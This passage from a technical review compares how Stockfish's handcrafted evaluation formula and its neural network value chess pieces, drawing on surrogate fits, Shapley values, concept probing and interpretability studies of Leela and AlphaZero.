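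Training also adds randomness. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), models that differed only in their random starting weights often had markedly different attributions for the same input, even when they predicted the same class. Thackshanaramana's results are consistent with this. Among pairs of neural networks with the same prediction, the average rank correlation was 0.552, and 34.4% of pairs disagreed substantially. Between neural networks and linear models, which add up weighted features much as a simple handcrafted evaluator does, the average was 0.509, and 46.9% of pairs disagreed substantially.

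In both studies, two predictions match if they are the same class, which is a looser standard than two expected scores within 0.03 of each other. Even so, two networks' predictions differed from each other almost as much as a network's differed from a linear model's. A comparison between a formula and a network therefore needs a second network, trained the same way from different starting weights, to show how much disagreement arises between evaluators of the same kind.

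## What large samples show about the two kinds of evaluator

A single position can't show whether a difference between two evaluators is typical. The best evidence on this comes from Pálsson and Björnsson, who scored 100,000 positions from Leela's data with both evaluators in Stockfish 14.1, without search. They examined how each score changes across the sample with the number of pieces on each side, and how well the formula's terms account for it, rather than removing pieces from positions.

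### Average piece values from a linear surrogate

A linear surrogate is a weighted sum fitted to imitate a more complicated evaluator. To get piece values, Pálsson and Björnsson gave the surrogate only the difference in the number of pieces of each type:

score ≈ *w*ₚ·Δpawns + *w*ₙ·Δknights + *w*ᵦ·Δbishops + *w*ᵣ·Δrooks + *w*ᵩ·Δqueens

If White has one more bishop than Black, Δbishops is 1. The five fitted weights are those that minimise the total squared difference between this sum and the evaluator's score across all positions. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives a value in pawns. For example, if the weights were 1,900 units for a queen and 200 for a pawn, the queen would be worth 9.5 pawns.

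The surrogate compares positions from games in which one side has an extra rook with other positions in which it doesn't, whereas a removal value compares a position with an artificial copy that lacks a rook. Using game positions avoids illegal boards, but each fitted value also includes the effect of whatever else tends to differ when one side has an extra piece. If players who give up a pawn usually get an attack worth a third of a pawn in return, the fitted value of a pawn will be about a third too low. The surrogate also gives every rook the same value, wherever it stands.

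Both evaluators' piece values were close to the textbook values. The formula's were slightly higher, most of all for the queen, and the network's were slightly lower. The paper shows these values only as bars, without exact figures. Pálsson and Björnsson also tried minimising absolute instead of squared errors. Using squared errors gave slightly lower piece values, but the contrast between the evaluators stayed the same.

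The network's lower values don't establish that it gives more weight to other things, such as the position of the pieces, because the values are ratios to the pawn. Pálsson makes this inference in his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), but a difference in pawn values alone can change the ratios. Suppose two evaluators both count a knight as 600 units and a queen as 1,800, but one counts a pawn as 200 and the other as 180. Measured in pawns, the first values the knight at 3 and the queen at 9, and the second values them at 3.33 and 10. The second seems to value both pieces more highly, especially the queen, although the two evaluators differ only in how they value pawns.

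The bars show the same pattern, so the network may value pawns more than the formula does. Another possibility is that the network's score grows more slowly once one side is far ahead, which would make a straight-line fit give the queen too low a weight. The five weights before division would help distinguish these explanations, since the two evaluators in version 14.1 share an internal unit.

### Pawns gain value as the board empties

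Pálsson and Björnsson repeated the fit for four stages of the game: 25 to 32 pieces on the board, 17 to 24, 9 to 16, and 8 or fewer. In both evaluators, the gap in value between pawns and the other pieces narrowed as the game went on. Pálsson and Björnsson suggest this is because a one-pawn lead often decides an endgame.

People built much of this trend into the formula. Stockfish's code gives a pawn 126 units in the middlegame and 208 in the endgame, while a queen's value rises only from 2,538 to 2,682. The queen's basic value therefore falls from about 20 pawns to 13. The surrogate's average is much closer to 9, probably because an extra pawn usually brings other bonuses, such as those for a passed pawn, which the surrogate includes in the pawn's value.

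Before training, the network's direct path from the inputs to the score used the formula's middlegame piece values for every stage of the game. The trend therefore came from the scores of the training positions. For both evaluators, the average value of a queen depends on how many endgames the sample contains.

### How well the formula's terms predict the network's score

A second surrogate used the formula's 13 terms as inputs instead of piece counts. Pálsson and Björnsson measured its success with *r*², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces:

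*r*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is the evaluator's score for a position, *ŷ* is the surrogate's prediction and *ȳ* is the average score. The result is 1 if every prediction is perfect and 0 if the surrogate always predicts the average.

The surrogate's *r*² was 0.999 for the formula, as expected for a score that is the sum of these terms, but only 0.497 for the network. Even with weights fitted to the network's scores, the surrogate's typical error was √(1 − 0.497) = 0.71 times the spread of those scores. The paper calls this considerable disagreement between the evaluators. In the thesis, Pálsson presents the same result as evidence that the network contains substantial knowledge that people can understand.

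Some of the unexplained half may have little to do with the long-term value of pieces. Pálsson and Björnsson drew their positions at random and don't mention excluding those in the middle of an exchange, where the formula may count a queen that the opponent is about to capture.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found this problem in a related experiment in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They used the activity inside AlphaZero's network to predict the score of Stockfish 8's handcrafted formula, then examined the worst 0.05% of predictions. In 12 of these positions, the prediction favoured White more than the formula did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Limiting the Stockfish 14.1 sample to quiet positions would show how much of the disagreement comes from pending captures.

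### Shapley values for the terms

To find which terms matter most, Pálsson and Björnsson used Shapley values to divide the overall *r*² among the 13 terms. The "players" are now the terms instead of the pieces. A coalition is a subset of the terms, and its value is the *r*² of a surrogate that uses only those terms.

With two terms, A and B, the Shapley value of A is

½ · *r*²(A) + ½ · [*r*²(A and B) − *r*²(B)]

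Suppose A alone explains 0.70 of the variation, B alone explains 0.30, and both together still explain 0.70. A then gets 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55, and B gets 0.15 + 0 = 0.15. B gets credit even though it adds nothing once A is included, because B alone can partly substitute for A.

The results are below. The last column divides the network's values by their sum, 0.749, so that they add up to 1, as the formula's do:

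| Term | Formula | Network | Network, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 0.550 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.250 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Six other terms | 0.026 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

After rescaling, material accounts for nearly the same share of the explained variation in the network (55%) as in the formula (57%). Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material than the formula does. The raw values seem to support this, but most of the network's values are lower because the terms explain less of its score.

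The result for king safety is much clearer, since its share is less than a third as large in the network as in the formula. This means that the network's score rarely follows the formula's measure of danger to the king, though the network may still account for that danger in another way. Pálsson and Björnsson suggest that the network's way is better, and they also found little trace of the formula's measure when they probed the network's first layer. Passed pawns, by contrast, have a larger share in the network than in the formula.

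Winnable has a much lower weight in the full surrogate for the network than in the formula, yet its Shapley value is higher. This is possible because the formula calculates Winnable partly from the size of a side's lead, so in a coalition without material, the term can stand in for material, like term B in the example. Its high Shapley value of 0.187 therefore doesn't show that the network corrects for hard-to-win endings in the same way as the formula.

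The Shapley values also describe variation across the sample, not points in a particular position. A term that decides a few games but is close to zero in the rest gets a low value. Material gets a high value partly because the material balance varies so much between positions.

In a third surrogate, Pálsson and Björnsson replaced material and imbalance with piece counts and simple features. The network's score tended to be higher for a side that had two bishops, control of an open file or connected rooks, or whose opponent had doubled pawns. They don't report a corresponding fit for the formula, so it's unclear from this result whether the two evaluators differ over these features.

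### Two totals that should match

The Shapley values should add up to the *r*² of the surrogate with all 13 terms. They do for the formula, where the sum is 1.000 and the *r*² is 0.999, but not for the network, where the sum is 0.749 and the reported *r*² is 0.497.

Neither the paper nor the thesis's chapter on the study explains the gap. In the chapter, Pálsson repeats the table of Shapley values and says that the terms explain approximately 50% of the variation. Confusing *r*² with the correlation *r* wouldn't explain the gap, because the square root of 0.497 is 0.705. Sampling error is also unlikely to be this large when the formula's values add up almost perfectly.

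The two numbers may come from different fits. Minimising squared errors gives the highest possible *r*² on the positions used for the fit, so a surrogate that minimised absolute errors would score lower. Pálsson and Björnsson tried both methods, but there is no evidence that they used a different one for each number.

If 0.749 is correct, the formula's terms explain about three quarters of the variation in the network's score, and the evaluators disagree much less than the paper suggests. If 0.497 is correct, the network's Shapley values are about 50% too high in total, though the rescaled column would still be correct if the error affected every term in proportion. Pálsson has published the code, and 13 terms have only 8,192 subsets, so someone could find out which figure is correct by fitting a surrogate to every subset.

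### Positions where the evaluators favour opposite sides

Of the positions in which the two evaluators clearly favoured opposite sides, Pálsson and Björnsson printed four. The next table adds the material in each position by the beginner's count:

| Position | Material | Formula favours | Network favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| White can fork Black's king and rook | Black leads 15 to 12 | Black | White |
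| Black can promote a pawn with check | White leads 2 to 1 | White | Black |
| Black's queen and rook attack White's king | White leads 19 to 17 | Black | White, slightly |
| White's pieces attack Black's king | Black leads 32 to 29 | White | Black, slightly |

In the first position, White's knight on e4 can move to f6, attacking the king on g8 and a rook on d7. Black has to move the king, and White takes the rook. In the second, each side has a pawn close to promotion, and it is Black's move. Black promotes on b1, and the new queen checks White's king on g6, so White has no time to promote. The formula would need a search to find either sequence, but the network's score already reflected both.

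The other two positions show the reverse. The formula weighted the attack on the king so heavily that it favoured the attacker even though the attacker was two or three pawns down. Pálsson and Björnsson found that it often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king at once. This can happen because the formula squares the danger total.

The network's evaluation therefore disagrees with the material count in the first two positions and agrees with it in the last two. This is another reason to doubt that the network simply gives less weight to material. It is better described as responding more accurately to what the attacking pieces could achieve.

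The fork also shows how this could affect the value of a single piece. By the beginner's count, White is 3 points behind before the fork, 2 points ahead after winning the rook, and 6 points behind if the knight is missing. An evaluator that fully accounted for the fork would give the knight a removal value of 2 − (−6) = 8. One that only counted material would give it −3 − (−6) = 3. The two could agree on the average value of a knight and still differ by 5 points here.

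The paper doesn't report how many such positions there were or how many of them involved forks, promotions or attacks on the king, so the four examples show what kinds of error can occur but not how common they are. Choosing positions this way also tends to pick sharp ones, because a small disagreement about the value of a well-placed bishop will rarely make two evaluators favour opposite sides.

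### Piece values from AlphaZero

Two DeepMind studies used similar surrogates to get piece values for AlphaZero. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, fitted theirs to 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at about one second per move. They used the same five piece differences but passed the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve:

predicted result = tanh(*w*₀ + *w*ₚ·Δpawns + *w*ₙ·Δknights + *w*ᵦ·Δbishops + *w*ᵣ·Δrooks + *w*ᵩ·Δqueens)

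The actual result is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Converted to an expected score between 0 and 1, the curve has the same form as the Lichess formula:

(1 + tanh *x*) / 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*x*))

The curve accounts for how results flatten when one side is far ahead, so the weights don't have to. This may be one reason the queen came out at 9.5 pawns, compared with about 5 in the removal values of Tang and colleagues.

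Tomašev and colleagues fitted AlphaZero's piece values to the results of finished games, so the values reflect AlphaZero's whole play, including its search. Tang and colleagues mistakenly describe them as based on AlphaZero's predicted outcomes. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against treating the values as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are longer and less varied than human games.

The same study includes versions of chess with changed rules, which show how much a value in pawns depends on the pawns:

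| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Torpedo chess, with faster pawns | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The knight moves the same way in all three games. Its value falls from 3.05 to 1.8 pawns mostly because the pawns become stronger. The smaller gap between Stockfish's two evaluators could have a similar cause.

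McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero's evaluator more directly. They fitted the same kind of curve to the network's own prediction of the result, without search, using about 100,000 positions from human games. They included only positions where the two sides had different numbers of at least one type of piece. The values approached the conventional ones after 128,000 of the network's million training steps. They minimised absolute errors rather than squared errors, which had systematically produced piece weights that were too low, according to the longer 2021 version of their paper.

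Results from human games support the same conclusion. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, applied logistic regression, which fits a similar curve, to a large sample of online games and found values for the major pieces close to the traditional ones.

A handcrafted formula, two neural networks and the results of games played by people and programs all give roughly the textbook piece values. Average piece values therefore do little to distinguish the two kinds of evaluator. Any large differences must come from how an evaluator adjusts a piece's value to the position, which a surrogate based on piece counts leaves out.

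AlphaZero's network came to follow Stockfish's handcrafted king-safety term to some extent, whereas Stockfish's own network hardly did. McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluation at different stages of training from six terms of Stockfish 8's formula. Material gained a clear weight first, after 2,000 steps. King safety, mobility and threats followed after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially from 32,000 steps on. Imbalance ended up with almost no weight.

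The two studies used different versions of the formula, different positions and different measures, so they don't show that AlphaZero gives more weight to king safety. But they do make it risky to assume that neural evaluators in general have only a weak link with the formula's king-safety term.

### No piece-by-piece comparison at this scale

No study from 2026 appears to compare handcrafted and neural evaluators piece by piece on a large sample. Tang and colleagues come closest, but all their removal values come from Stockfish 17, which has no handcrafted evaluator.

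The removal of Stockfish's formula in 2023 probably explains part of this gap. Sandmann and colleagues note that no newer handcrafted evaluator has replaced it, and they used the formula from Stockfish 8, released in 2016, for their work on Leela. Researchers who want to study the strongest current programs have little reason to return to version 14.1.

Comparing the two evaluators on a large sample would take little computing time. For 100,000 positions with 20 pieces each besides the kings, removal values require 21 scores per position from each evaluator, or 4.2 million in total. At 100,000 static scores a second, that would take 42 seconds.

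## Finding the heuristic behind a difference

An attribution shows how much a piece adds to a score, but not why. If the handcrafted formula values a White rook 0.4 pawns higher than the network does, the cause could be the open file the rook stands on, the number of squares it can reach or the bishop it attacks. The formula has a separate bonus for each of these, so a researcher can look up the cause there. The network has no such bonuses, so the researcher has to guess a heuristic and test it.

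### Tracing a rook's value through the formula

When a researcher compares the formula's table of terms with and without a rook, each heuristic shows up in its own row. Stockfish's 2022 source code gives these amounts for some common cases, in internal units:

| The rook... | Row | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| stands on a file with no pawns | Rooks | +49 | +26 |
| stands on a file with only enemy pawns | Rooks | +18 | +8 |
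| stands on a file where its own pawn is stuck | Rooks | −10 | −5 |
| can reach ten squares instead of six | Mobility | +21 | +51 |
| attacks an undefended bishop | Threats | +116 | +99 |

Removing either the rook or the bishop ends the last bonus, so the bishop is worth 116 middlegame units less to Black while White's rook attacks it. The code gives the bonus once for each attacked piece, however many rooks attack it. If two rooks attack the same bishop, removing one rook leaves the bonus in place, so neither rook's removal value includes it.

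King safety can produce much larger changes. A rook that can give check on the next move, from a square the defender doesn't guard, adds 1,071 points of danger. If the danger was already 1,000, the middlegame penalty rises from 244 to 1,047 units, a difference worth more than six pawns at that stage. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* found that the formula overestimates attacks in which a rook or queen can threaten the king immediately, and this bonus is a likely reason.

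### A paired test for the open file

Researchers can test a proposed heuristic on both evaluators by comparing two positions that differ in one feature and checking whether the piece's value changes as the heuristic predicts. The example below shows how to design such a test and doesn't report results. The formula's figures come from working through the code by hand, and someone would have to run the network to get its figures.

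White has a king on g1, a rook on d1, a knight on f3 and seven pawns. Black has a king on g8, a rook on f8, a knight on f6 and seven pawns. Only one pawn on each side changes place:

- Open d-file: `5rk1/ppp2pp1/4pn1p/8/8/4PN1P/PPP2PP1/3R2K1 w - - 0 1`
- White pawn on d3: `5rk1/ppp2pp1/3p1n1p/8/8/3P1N1P/PPP2PP1/3R2K1 w - - 0 1`
- White pawn on d4: `5rk1/ppp2pp1/3p1n1p/8/3P4/5N1P/PPP2PP1/3R2K1 w - - 0 1`

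Moving pawns also changes the score for reasons that have nothing to do with the rook. Comparing removal values instead of scores takes care of most of this:

effect of the open file = [*E*(open) − *E*(open without the rook)] − [*E*(d3) − *E*(d3 without the rook)]

Any effect of the pawn moves that is the same with and without the rook cancels out. The boards have 20 pieces with the rook and 19 without it, including kings, so the network uses the same set of small layers for every board.

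With so few pieces left, the endgame figures count almost in full. For the rook on d1, the formula predicts:

| Version | Squares counted | Mobility | Rooks | Threats | Rook's gain over the d3 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open d-file | 10 | 153 | 26 | −14 | +63 |
| Pawn on d4 | 8 | 133 | 0 | 0 | +31 |
| Pawn on d3 | 6 | 102 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the open file the rook can reach 12 squares, but the code leaves out d5 and d6 because Black pawns guard them. The rook's position there also lowers White's score in the Threats row by 14 endgame units. The code gives a side 7 units for each square that both sides attack, unless the other side protects the square well, for example with a pawn. The rook and Black's forces both attack d5, d6, d7 and d8, and Black gets the bonus for all four squares while White gets it only for d7 and d8. The Winnable row has to be checked separately because it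 depends on which side is ahead and could add to these figures or cancel part of them.

The constants also vary slightly between versions, although the developers later described the formula as frozen. In Debian's copy of the Stockfish 12 code, the gains are +68 and +31. In version 14.1, the open file should therefore add about 0.3 pawns to the rook's value, ignoring Winnable.

The version with a pawn on d4 separates mobility from the open file, two heuristics that usually go together, because it gives the rook more squares but leaves the file closed. If the network's value for the rook rises there and rises further on the open file, the network is probably responding to mobility. If the value rises only on the open file, the open file is the better explanation. If it hardly changes in either case, neither heuristic explains the rook's value in these positions.

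A small effect would still be hard to interpret. In the d3 and d4 versions, the rook can move next turn to the e-file, which has no pawns, but the formula gives no bonus for that. The network's training scores came from searches, so its score may already reflect this move, which would make the closed d-file look less harmful. Closing the e-file with another pair of pawns would remove this problem, but the board would then have 22 pieces, and the network would switch to a different set of small layers.

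### A sheltered or exposed king

The same method can test whether an attacker gains value when the enemy king loses its pawn cover. It should in the formula, because the code subtracts three quarters of the shelter score from the danger total and then squares the total. The rook in the earlier example added 166 points of danger next to a knight. If the danger is 1,000 without the rook, adding it lowers the defender's score by (1,166² − 1,000²) / 4,096 = 88 units. If the shelter score is 200 units lower, the danger starts at 1,150, and the same rook lowers the defender's score by 100 units.

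The gain of 12 units is small compared with the roughly 800 that a safe check can add. Moving a pawn away from a king often opens a line for such a check, and the test would then measure the check instead of the shelter. The positions therefore need to weaken the king's cover without creating a new checking square, and the King safety row shows whether they do.

A paired test can rule a heuristic out more easily than it can establish one. If the rook's value in the network doesn't change when the file opens, the open file doesn't explain the difference in that position. If it does change, something else about the same pawn move may be responsible.

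### Reading concepts from the network's activity

Concept probing looks inside the network. A researcher runs many positions through it, records the numbers that one layer produces, and trains a simple model, called a probe, to predict a concept such as mobility from them. For a concept with a numerical value, the usual probe is a weighted sum:

predicted concept = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

The *z* values are the layer's outputs, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the probe predicts the concept well on positions it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about the concept in a form that is easy to read out.

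*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* applied such probes to the input and output of the first layer of Stockfish 14.1's network. The input serves as a baseline because some concepts are easy to read from the board itself. Material, for instance, is close to a count of the pieces.

Every concept was easier to read after the first layer than at the input. Accuracy for Winnable more than quadrupled, while accuracy for Space hardly improved. The paper links this difference to importance, calling Winnable the second most important term for the network's score and Space the least important. The pattern is suggestive, but three other terms in the paper's table have lower Shapley values than Space.

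The probe results also varied with the number of pieces on the board. Winnable and passed pawns became easier to read as pieces left the board, and material was easy to read throughout. King safety and threats were generally hard to read, though somewhat easier when there were many pieces or between five and eight.

The poor probe results for king safety fit the view in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* that the network judges it in its own, better way, but they would also fit a network that ignored king safety. Most of the support therefore comes from the attacking positions where the network's scores were more realistic than the formula's. There were only a few of these positions, and they don't show what the network computes in place of the formula's term.

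In the same study, the scores from Stockfish's network reflected forks and promotions even though the network learns only evaluations. McGrath and colleagues had attributed similar tactical abilities in AlphaZero's network to its learning moves and evaluations together, but the Stockfish result shows that a network doesn't need training on moves to value a knight more highly when it can fork.

### When a readable concept matters

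A network can contain information that it doesn't use. In 2024, Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured how often probing misleads in this way. They trained a network with the design used in Stockfish 15.1, then trained six more, each without the positions that showed one particular concept. Each of the six played 9,000 games against the regular network. The loss in playing strength served as the measure of the concept's importance:

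| Positions left out of training | Loss in Elo |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The five dark-square pawns were a deliberately useless concept, and the loss of 1.8 is within the margin of error.

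Probe accuracy on the regular network correlated with these losses at 0.68 to 0.73, depending on the type of probe. The probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although leaving out the bishop pair reduced strength twice as much, so probe accuracy alone didn't show how much each pair mattered. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that probes detected the bishop pair most clearly late in AlphaZero's training, in the middle to late layers. That alone doesn't show how much the pair adds to AlphaZero's evaluation, either.

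Importance correlated more strongly with how much harder a concept became to read when the network had trained without it. This correlation was 0.92 when the probes were small neural networks. With only six concepts, though, both correlations are uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97 for 0.73, and from about 0.4 to 0.99 for 0.92.

Pálsson and Björnsson also found that weighted-sum probes can miss information. They trained a separate network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it. As training continued, the weighted-sum probe got worse at using those numbers to tell whether White had a queen, even though the rebuilt positions showed that the information was still there. The 2023 study used weighted-sum probes on Stockfish's small network, so some of its poor results for king safety could come from the probe.

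The retrained networks give the most direct evidence about piece values. Using the same kind of linear surrogate as in their earlier work, Pálsson and Björnsson found that the network trained without bishop-pair advantages gave the second bishop a lower value than the other networks did. Training without queen advantages lowered the queen's value by about half a pawn. However, training without knight-pair advantages raised the second knight's value, and leaving out rook-pair advantages changed little.

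So what a network learns about a combination of pieces affects the value of the pieces in it. But these values are averages over many positions, and removing positions from the training data also removes whatever else tends to occur in them. Retraining can show that bishop-pair positions affected a bishop's average value, but not how much of the bishop's value in one middlegame depends on the pair.

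### How Leela's layers weigh the handcrafted concepts

Leela's larger network lets researchers follow a decision through many layers. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move probabilities that each of its 15 layers would produce if the later layers added nothing. Then they measured which concepts from Stockfish 8's formula those moves would improve:

preference = Σ *p*(*m*) · [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before *m*)]

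The sum runs over all legal moves *m*, where *p*(*m*) is the probability a layer gives the move and *c* is the value of the concept. A layer that puts most of its probability on moves that protect the player's own king has a high preference for king safety.

Early and middle layers favoured threats and attacks on the enemy king. Later layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats. This shift helps explain why the final output got some puzzles wrong that an intermediate layer had solved. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice.

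To test the explanation, Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's internal activity so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The change recovered 71.7% of those puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. Preferences related to the handcrafted concepts therefore influence Leela's moves. However, the formula's terms are only stand-ins for whatever the network computes, and Sandmann and colleagues ran the causal tests on a single network.

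In nearly all of these puzzles, Leela's evaluation favours the right move, but its move probabilities are low for the sacrifice. Failing to sacrifice a piece therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Leela overvalues it, and a removal value computed from Leela's evaluation could be reasonable even when its most probable move isn't.

### From one feature to one move

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) extracted features from BT4, a Leela network. Features are patterns of internal activity that each tend to represent one thing, such as "an own pawn on this square". To extract them, they trained simpler replacements for the network's layers in which only a few units are active at a time. They then checked a selection of the features against rules of chess. A feature for an enemy knight was correct every time, while some features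 for tactical patterns were correct in only about two thirds of cases.

Their main example is a position where White can give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. White's bishop on d3 supports the queen. Black's rook on f7 would defend h7 if Black's own knight on g7 weren't in the way. BT4 gives the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture with 35.8%. Lin and colleagues changed the network's activity, or the board, and recorded the new probability:

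| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut three links that carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Copy the feature for the rook's protection from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Switch off the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |

The drop to 9.3% is good evidence for a learned heuristic. BT4 is much less likely to choose the capture when its internal activity represents h7 as protected by the rook. A handcrafted formula would compute the same protection from the positions of the rook and the knight.

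The boards with and without the g2 pawn form a paired test. The feature experiment gives nearly the same result as removing the pawn, so the pawn probably affects the move through this feature. The reason is less clear. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's queen on h3 look protected, which makes the network less likely to move it. But directly changing the feature linked to the queen's protection raised the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 63 for removing the pawn, so most of the effect needs another explanation.

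This example also shows that a piece's effect on a move can differ greatly from its value. White has checkmate with or without the g2 pawn, so a perfect evaluator would give the pawn a removal value of zero, but removing it more than triples the probability of the right move.

Researchers are finding similar features and heuristics in Maia-3, a related network that predicts human moves. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features that can be assigned to single squares, which could help link a feature to the piece on that square. Litman traced knight forks in Maia-3 to one attention head, a component that passes information between squares. Disabling that head reduced the odds of the forking move by a factor of about 16, while disabling any other head in the same layer reduced them by at most about 15%. Litman's published demonstration is very small, and he says a fuller analysis of hundreds of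 forks will follow.

Most of this work measures moves, but piece values depend on the evaluation. Lin and colleagues found two features in BT4's last layer that respond to the evaluation, one for positions the network scores as nearly won and one for those it scores as nearly lost. Both reflect the overall evaluation and don't divide it among the pieces. To connect a heuristic with a piece's value, a researcher could compute the rook's removal value from the network's evaluation with the feature for the rook's protection on and off, and compare the two.

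## Testing whether a difference comes from the evaluator or from the method

When the handcrafted evaluator and the network value the same rook differently, the cause may be the method that produced the values. Because the handcrafted evaluator's formula is public, a researcher can calculate what a piece should be worth and check whether the method returns that figure, which isn't possible with the network.

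### Running the method on a known formula

The easiest case is the beginner's count, where removal values and Shapley values should both come to exactly 5 for every White rook. If they don't, the program has a mistake in it, such as a wrong sign or a badly edited FEN. The Material row of Stockfish's formula works the same way, as long as the middlegame and endgame figures stay separate. (The phase that blends them changes when a piece comes off.)

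When a term depends on several pieces, the constant in the code may not be the right value for an individual piece. Suppose a White rook stands on a file whose only pawn is Black's. The code gives the rook 18 middlegame units, and would give it 49 if the pawn were gone. Removing the rook lowers White's score by 18, and removing the pawn raises it by 31. The rook's Shapley value is 33.5, because it adds 49 in the half of all orders where it is placed before the pawn and 18 in the other half. The pawn's Shapley value is −15.5, and the two values add up to the 18 units in the code.

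| Part of the formula | Piece | Removal value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner's count | Rook | 5 | 5 |
| File with no pawns | Rook | 49 | 49 |
| File with one enemy pawn | Rook | 18 | 33.5 |
| | Enemy pawn | −31 | −15.5 |
| King danger from a knight and a rook | Knight | 197 | 136.5 |
| | Rook | 166 | 105.5 |

Someone who expected a Shapley value of 18 for the rook in the third row would reject a correct program. The first two rows can't reveal sampling error because the rook adds the same amount in every order. Testing the sampling requires one of the later rows, where the gains vary.

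Passing these tests shows that the arithmetic is right. But a method that works on the formula can still mislead on a network, because the formula adds up its terms the same way on any board, while the network learned from boards of a particular kind. In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler suggest testing explanation methods on an oracle, a program that always gives the right answer, so that a trained network's errors don't affect the result.

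A researcher could also train a network of Stockfish's design to copy the handcrafted formula's static scores on positions from games, then compute piece values for both. The two would have the same priorities wherever the copying succeeded. If their values for a rook still differed by 0.3 pawns on average, a difference of 0.3 between the formula and Stockfish's real network would not be evidence that their priorities differ.

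### Boards that games don't produce

Many coalitions are very unlike positions from games. If each side has a queen, exactly one third of the weight in any other piece's Shapley value goes to boards with only one of the queens, however many pieces there are. Such positions do occur in games, but the side without a queen usually has compensation.

If each side has a queen, two rooks, a bishop, a knight and five pawns, the squared piece values of both sides add up to 308. The average squared difference in material, over all the boards that the random orders pass through, is this sum divided by 6, or 51.3. Its square root is 7.2, so the typical material difference is more than the value of a rook.

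Networks have had trouble with such boards. Chess Engines Diary (2021) reproduces the developers' notes on a new network design, which describe the previous network's scores for very unbalanced positions as skewed towards zero. The formula counts extra material in full, so comparing it with that older network would have produced a low value for the queen even if the two agreed about queens in ordinary positions. The new design added the direct path from the inputs to the score, and according to Stockfish's announcement of version 14, the network handles large imbalances better. This is another reason to use version 14.1 instead of 12 or 13, though the improvement doesn't remove the problem.

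Strange boards can also give a piece a sensible-looking value for an unexpected reason. In a position from the game Khismatullin–Eljanov, Spinnato's method highlighted Black's passed pawn on d3. Part of the pawn's calculated value came from several altered boards on which White gives mate if the pawn is missing, whereas a chess player would value it because it might promote.

Removing a single piece causes a milder form of the problem. Tang and colleagues discuss an opening position in which their predictor valued White's pawns on a2 and h2 much lower than White's other pawns. They explain that removing either pawn opens a file for the rook behind it. The low values therefore partly reflect a benefit to the rook that White couldn't get in a real game by simply removing the pawn.

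A researcher can find out how much strange boards matter without scoring any new ones. A Shapley value is the plain average, over coalition sizes, of what the piece adds to coalitions of each size:

Sh(*i*) = (1/*n*) · (average gain with 0 other pieces + average gain with 1 + … + average gain with *n* − 1)

Subtracting one evaluator's figures from the other's at each army size shows where the two differ. A difference that appears only when most of the army is missing has little to do with the position on the board.

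Two other tests almost entirely avoid unusual positions. One moves the piece to a poor square instead of removing it. If moving a White knight from e5 to a1 lowers the network's score by 90 units and the formula's by 40, the evaluators differ in how much they value having the knight on e5 rather than a1, since the material is unchanged. This test measures only the part of the knight's value that depends on its square, but the large samples suggest the evaluators differ most on that part. The other test removes a knight of each colour, as an exchange would. This keeps the material balance unchanged and measures the two knights against each other.

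### When removing a piece switches the sub-network

Stockfish has eight sets of small layers, or sub-networks, and chooses one by the number of pieces on the board. The rule is the piece count minus one, divided by four, according to the developers' notes in Chess Engines Diary, the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* (2021) and Pálsson's thesis. Removing one piece therefore switches the sub-network only on boards with 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 or 29 pieces.

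Sobczyk's example from 2021 has 25. His printout includes the score that each sub-network would give the full board. The program printed these from Black's side, and the table turns them round to White's:

| Sub-network | Normally used for | Score of the 25-piece board |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 pieces | +1.13 |
| 1 | 5 to 8 | +0.43 |
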